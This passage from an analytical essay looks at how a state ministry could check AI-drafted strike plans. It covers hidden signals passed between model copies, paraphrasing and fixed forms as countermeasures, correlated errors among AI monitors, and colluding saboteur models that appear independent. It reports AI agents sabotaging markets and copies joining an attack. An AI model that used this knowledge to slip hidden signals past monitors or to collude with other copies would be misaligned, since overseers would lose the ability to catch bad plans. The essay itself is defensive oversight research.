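Officials would have trouble testing for the problem afterwards. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students can pick up not only the teacher's trait but also related ones, so a test for the original trait may miss the change. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds that existing ways to find or suppress the effect require knowing which trait to look for, and a ministry worried about an unknown hidden aim doesn't know which trait that is.

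All these experiments concern training. Reading an assessment doesn't normally change a reviewer's weights, so the experiments don't show that a reviewer would react to the traces in one report as a student model reacts to training on 10,000 examples. They matter more directly if the ministry trains next year's reviewer on this year's reports. Having a copy paraphrase those reports would then be poor protection. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data comes from and testing the model that wrote it, which may still work when inspecting the text doesn't.

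### When the exact words matter

Some messages can't safely be reworded much. Dropping "not" from an order not to strike before the workers leave, for example, could get people killed. The War Department warned that a clerk could easily drop that word from a decoded message and would probably miss the omission when rereading it, so it recommended that a second person check the message.

Rewording can also change how strong an instruction is. In February 1943 the State Department told its legation in Switzerland to stop accepting most reports meant for private persons in the United States, which affected Jewish organisations trying to send news out of Europe. The copy in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Riegner Report* is headed "Paraphrase of telegram sent". It reads "we would suggest that you do not accept reports", and someone with only this copy can't tell whether the original was a suggestion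 or an order.

Legal wording has the same weakness. If a paraphraser describes the expected harm to civilians as "significant" instead of "excessive", it changes the legal test, because harm can be significant without being excessive. A paraphraser also has to copy coordinates exactly, because one wrong digit could put the strike on a different building.

Gisler and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how often this kind of damage gets past a filter. Among the insulting sentences that had passed, they found seven about dolphins (0.3% of those accepted) and two about eagles (0.1%) where the paraphrase had softened or reversed the insult. At those rates, a ministry that paraphrased 1,000 reports a day, each 20 sentences long, would change the meaning of 20 to 60 sentences. A neutral paraphraser should make fewer such changes than one instructed to love the animal, but intelligence reports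 are harder to reword than single sentences about dolphins.

Evidence logs should keep the original wording, because an investigator who suspects a signal has to see it and because rewording a signed record would break its signature. The War Department preferred any copy its clerks kept of a secret message to be a paraphrase, which made sense when the main danger was an enemy who might steal the file. A ministry that distrusts its own instances should instead store each signed original, before adding noise or paraphrasing, where human auditors can read it and the instances can't.

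### Forms instead of free text

A ministry can also reduce a writer's freedom of wording by requiring a set format. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Handbook Volume 5 Handbook 1* refers to a standard telegram format, in which drafters list the addressees and how urgent the message is. Armies have long taught their signallers set formats, too. These formats presumably also made messages easier to handle.

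Officials can calculate a limit on how much hidden information a form can carry, which they can't do for a paraphrase. If an honest assessor could fill in the form in N equally acceptable ways, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ N bits. That is 10 bits for 1,024 ways and none if the facts allow only one. The limit holds whatever code the copies might share. It doesn't cover false entries, which officials have to catch by comparing the form with the original records.

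Predictable phrasing is much less risky for a modern ministry than it once was, because engineers now design ciphers to stay secure even when an enemy can guess parts of a message. The War Department called fixed habits of phrasing "a most dangerous practice" because predictable messages helped an enemy to break a code.

The bigger drawback now is that a form has no place for information its designers didn't expect. An assessor might know that farm workers sleep in the grain store at harvest time, but it couldn't report this on a form with boxes only for location, building type and confidence. Adding a box for other remarks would solve that problem, but it would also allow free wording again.

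For a strike plan, combining a form with rewording by a person would probably work best. A simple program could copy the coordinates, times and legal findings exactly and compare them with the records they came from. A person could reword the short box for remarks, which would take far less time than rewording the whole report, and a second person could compare the result with the original. For less serious paperwork, the form alone might be enough.

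### Failures that need no signal

Noise and paraphrasing do not correct a mistake that the copies share. They also cannot stop tacit coordination, in which the copies send no messages that officials could jam or reword.

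## Do different models give a state independent monitors?

Using a different model as the reviewer helps catch mistakes that copies of one model would share, but models from rival companies still make many of the same mistakes. Software engineers found the same problem decades ago in programs that people had written separately.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile decision

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer takes a majority vote of the programs' answers. If the programs fail on different inputs, the majority will rarely be wrong. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs do fail on different inputs in an experiment published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile at an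 incoming threat. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Individual programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. A shared teacher can't explain this, because the joint failures involved programs from both universities. A programmer with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none made mistakes that caused failures on the same cases.

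Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' geometry. A program can tell whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Monitors can also miss the same bad plans without sharing a particular mistake, if some plans are harder to catch than others. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of the easy bad plans and 50% of the hard ones, and one bad plan in ten is hard. Each monitor misses 5.9% overall, so if their misses were independent, about 0.35% of bad plans would get past both. Instead, 2.5% do, seven times as many, even if the monitors judge each plan separately. Changing the second monitor's model won't help much if the same plans are hard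 for the new model.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to develop N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard cases. They also objected that UCLA's latest study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

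Their best answer to the critics was a NASA-led experiment that used 20 programs and a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics took part in the experiment, and its results were also inconsistent with the programs failing independently. That makes it hard to blame the earlier result on careless students.

In the 1986 data, a majority vote among three programs still cut the failure rate from about 700 in a million to 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected about one-fortieth of the actual failures. A ministry would make the same kind of error if it multiplied the miss rates of two AI monitors to estimate how often both would miss the same thing.

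Testing won't easily show whether it is safe to assume that monitors fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption for software that must almost never fail. If two monitors each miss one bad plan in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same plan one time in a million. To check that rate, a ministry would need several million plans that it already knew to be bad.

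### The same task with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the missile task to AI coding agents. They used 23 models, run through five coding tools, and had each attempt the task in three programming languages, for 69 attempts in total. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 test cases, and 27 of those had no failures on the next million. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

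Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is very large when the points are almost in a line. Using different tools made only a modest difference to how often programs failed together. Among pairs of faulty programs written with different tools, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) written with the same tool.

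Majority votes among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence for N-version programming. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. Without that program, the average single program failed about 173 times, which isn't far above 131. Voting protected users much better against one unexpectedly bad program than against a mistake that many good programs shared.

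Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from a single model gave 24% of the benefit that independent failures would have given, and voting among programs from a mix of models gave 44%. Asking a model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made little difference.

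Their manual inspection also showed that mistakes can look more varied than they are. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. A ministry that compared only which plans two models had missed might likewise think the models had different weaknesses when they shared one.

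### How alike are different models' judgments?

A reviewer of strike plans judges claims more often than it writes code. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, compared four small models from different developers on questions about common misconceptions, with one true and one false answer to choose from. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for two runs of the same model and 0.40 for two different models. Using those averages, the formula for the effective number of monitors gives:

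| Monitors | All copies of one model | All different models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

By this measure, two different models are worth about as much as ten copies of one model. A ministry is unlikely to have the ten different models that the last column assumes. With five copies each of two models, the same averages give an effective number of about 1.7. Begin and colleagues report about 2.3 for a mixture of two of their models, but that figure seems to leave out the pairs of copies within the mixture.

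The 0.68 and 0.40 come from models that answered alone. The study also had ten copies of one Llama model trade in a simulated prediction market. They bet on which answer was true, and the price reflected their collective opinion. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%), and 40 copies did no better than ten. Questions about misconceptions may exaggerate the correlation, since they are designed to attract particular wrong answers.

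*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared far more models, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller collection, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time in the larger one, where chance would give 13%. Having the same developer raised the rate by about two percentage points in one collection and seven in the other. These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often that happened.

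Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other, which is closer to a reviewer's job. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect tended to be larger for models from the grader's own company. A more capable reviewer from another supplier can therefore still approve a weaker drafter's mistakes.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some models may have seen the answers in training, but the correlation was still 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions where this seemed most likely.

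That number is a poor guide to shared weaknesses because the study calculates error by subtracting the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, from each forecast, so every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Suppose two people independently pick a random number between 40% and 60% for each question, and half of the questions turn out to be yes. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99, although they share no reasoning. The study also doesn't compare two runs of one model, so it can't show how much a ministry would gain by changing supplier.

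It is unclear whether better models will be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and found that more capable pairs behaved more alike, while having the same supplier made no significant difference. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple mistakes that weaker ones shared. The tasks and measures differ too much to say which pattern would hold for intelligence reports, so a ministry would have to test its chosen models on its own kind of work.

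The trading study also shows that a shared false report can mislead AI traders. Ross and colleagues filled simulated markets with varying shares of AI traders, using one model at a time. With accurate information, more AI traders kept prices closer to the asset's true value. When every trader also read eight comments saying that the stated value was much too high, prices in AI-only markets strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as prices in markets with only random traders. The comments misled all three models, which came from two companies. The experiment did not include a mixed group, but mixing those three models probably would not have prevented the error. A reviewer therefore needs independent evidence even if it runs on a different model.

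### Why do rival companies' models err together?

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. If thousands of web pages repeat a mistake about what a weapons depot looks like from the air, models from several companies may learn it. Spiro found some sign that models also pick up human biases this way. Models made their largest errors on topics similar to those that human forecasters had gotten wrong before ChatGPT existed. The comparison covered only five topics, so it is weak evidence at best, but it suggests that a human reviewer might share some of the models' blind spots.

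Similar training methods may add to the problem. In preference training, a developer shows a model pairs of answers and adjusts it to favour the ones that people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after this step. The correlation between the errors of copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The experiment didn't test whether rival companies' models also converge, though this is plausible if their trainers reward similar answers.

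A developer can also train a new model on an older model's answers, which is often cheaper than collecting fresh material. The new model may learn the older one's mistakes, even if a different company sells it under a different name. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A buyer who relied on the names would have counted them as coming from two independent suppliers. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models, but training on the same answers or sharing a base model could produce such a match.

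A ministry can create shared errors itself by writing ambiguous instructions. In the repeated missile experiment, some programs failed because the specification didn't make clear how to measure an angle. If a ministry's targeting manual defines a depot as any guarded building with lorries arriving at night, every model that follows the manual may misclassify the grain store. This cause is the easiest to remove because the ministry can correct the manual without a new supplier.

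### Different mistakes, compatible aims

Models that make different mistakes may still be willing to collude. In some of their simulated markets, Begin and colleagues told part of the group to bet against the truth. Two of these saboteurs had an error correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.70 for two honest copies of the same model and 0.40 for honest models from different developers. An official who judged independence by error correlation alone would have picked the saboteurs as the better pair of monitors, although they were copies with the same harmful aim.

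There is less evidence about cooperation between different models than about their mistakes. In the test by Ballestero and colleagues, different models responded about as strongly as copies did to a reward for matching. Instances of a second OpenAI model also joined the Hugging Face attack. Neither finding shows how much less often a mixed group would collude than a group of copies in the same posts.

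Officials could accidentally give different models a reason to cooperate. If a ministry scores both the drafter and the reviewer on how many plans reach the commander on time, two unrelated models both benefit when the review finds no faults. It would be safer to score the reviewer on whether it catches faults officials have planted, and to penalise false alarms.

Copies of the same model can still disagree if they have different jobs, as Anthropic's copies did when their tasks conflicted. Role instructions can also make their mistakes less alike. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies separate roles, such as sceptic and subject expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. That is almost as low as the figure for different models, and the change takes only a few lines of instruction. But changing the instructions hardly helped in the programming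 tests, so a ministry shouldn't assume that a copy told to be sceptical will notice what the drafting copy overlooked.

### Who should check whom?

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal lets officers check one model's work with another but doesn't require it. If every officer chose at random among the portal's three models, the drafter and the reviewer would use the same one a third of the time. If 80% of officers used the default model and 10% used each of the others, the drafter and the reviewer would use the same one 66% of the time.

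The portal could prevent this by recording which model wrote each document and blocking that model from reviewing it. Suppliers would have to tell the ministry whenever they changed the model behind a product, and officials would still need to test for closely related models with different names.

The rule also has to apply to earlier documents, not just the last one. Suppose Gemini reads the thermal image, ChatGPT writes the plan and Gemini reviews it. The reviewer differs from the drafter, but it may repeat the mistake about the grain store because another copy of Gemini made it. A ministry with three models and seven documents can't use a different model for every step, but it should at least ensure that the reviewer differs from the model that made the factual claim on which the strike depends.

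A second model is only one of the possible checkers.

| Checker | What it can add | Main costs | New point of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | Some different mistakes | Another accreditation, contract and set of tests | A second supplier |
| Fixed program | The same test every time | Engineers must foresee each fault | Its reference lists and updates |
| Human reviewer | Knowledge from outside the file | Time, training and regular practice | Bribes, threats and deception |
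| Allied system | Possibly its own model and evidence | Delay and shared secrets | The ally's network |

A fixed program suits narrow questions, such as whether a target's coordinates match those of a school or hospital on a list. It is fast, and a drafter can't persuade it to change its answer. But it can still be wrong, as when one student in the 1986 experiment used the wrong variable in one place, and the program passed its 200 tests and then failed 1,297 times in a million. A ministry also shouldn't let the drafter's model write the checking program, since AI-written programs can contain the blind spots that officials want to catch.

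People seem to be more independent than models are. Spiro cites earlier work that puts the error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to 2.1 independent monitors, compared with 1.7 for three different models. That advantage shrinks if all three people read the same AI assessment before looking at the image. Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had adopted AI errors, but the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Those forecasters were also unusually skilled, and tired staff officers might defer more to the AI. Reviewers also need regular practice, or they may lose their skill.

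An ally's system can be the best of the four options if it brings its own observations. If it runs the same model as the ministry, consulting it adds delay and a security risk but provides only another copy of that model. The ally also has its own interests and might approve a strike that it wants for other reasons.

Using a second model to review plans makes it harder for an enemy to control decisions but easier for it to steal secrets. Suppose an enemy has a 2% chance each year of compromising any given model, and attacks on different models succeed independently. If one model both drafts and reviews plans, the enemy has a 2% chance of controlling both posts. With two models, that chance falls to 0.04%. But the chance that the enemy controls at least one of them rises to almost 4%, and a single compromised model can leak the plans it reads. A ministry can limit the damage by giving the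 reviewer only the files it needs for the plan it is reviewing.

It also matters whether the checkers talk to each other. Begin and colleagues compared their markets with debates in which ten agents exchanged arguments. With one saboteur among the ten, debate was right 74% of the time and the market 68%. With nine saboteurs, debate was right 44% of the time and the market 60%. Officials who worry about collusion should probably have each reviewer record a verdict before any discussion, so that a persuasive but wrong argument can't erase an honest objection.

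### The case for one well-tested model

A ministry might do better to find the best model available and test it thoroughly than to combine different models. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, no combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pairing solved 97% of the problems it attempted, while the better of its two models solved 98% on its own, because the other model introduced more errors than it corrected.

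Concentrating on one model also makes better use of scarce experts. If they examine 900 answers from one model and find no misses, its miss rate on similar cases is probably below about 0.33%. If they divide the 900 equally among three models and again find no misses, they can say only that each model's rate is probably below 1%. Knight and Leveson complained that almost nobody had checked whether the money for extra programs would have done more good in testing or mathematical proof.

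More testing may not expose the mistakes that different models share. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made the programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests tend to share the misconceptions of people who write programs. For example, if a ministry's analysts have never seen a grain store that looks like a depot, they won't include one in the test.

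The programming result also depends on majority voting, in which weak members can outvote a strong one. A review works differently if any single flag stops a plan. Suppose the best model misses 20 of 1,000 bad plans, and a weaker one misses 100, including 12 of those 20. Together they miss only 12, so adding even a clearly weaker reviewer stops eight more bad plans. But it also adds false alarms. If the weaker model wrongly flags 5% of sound plans, it raises up to 50 extra objections per 1,000 sound plans, and a commander who has dismissed 49 of them may not read the next one carefully.

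Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the work. For furniture orders, unnecessary objections waste more than they save, but 50 extra checks are worth making to avoid eight strikes on the wrong buildings. A ministry could measure the trade before committing to it. For a few months, the second model would review every plan and send its flags to a separate team of analysts instead of the commander. The analysts would examine each flag and could halt a strike. They would count the bad plans that only the second model had caught and the hours they had spent on its false alarms.
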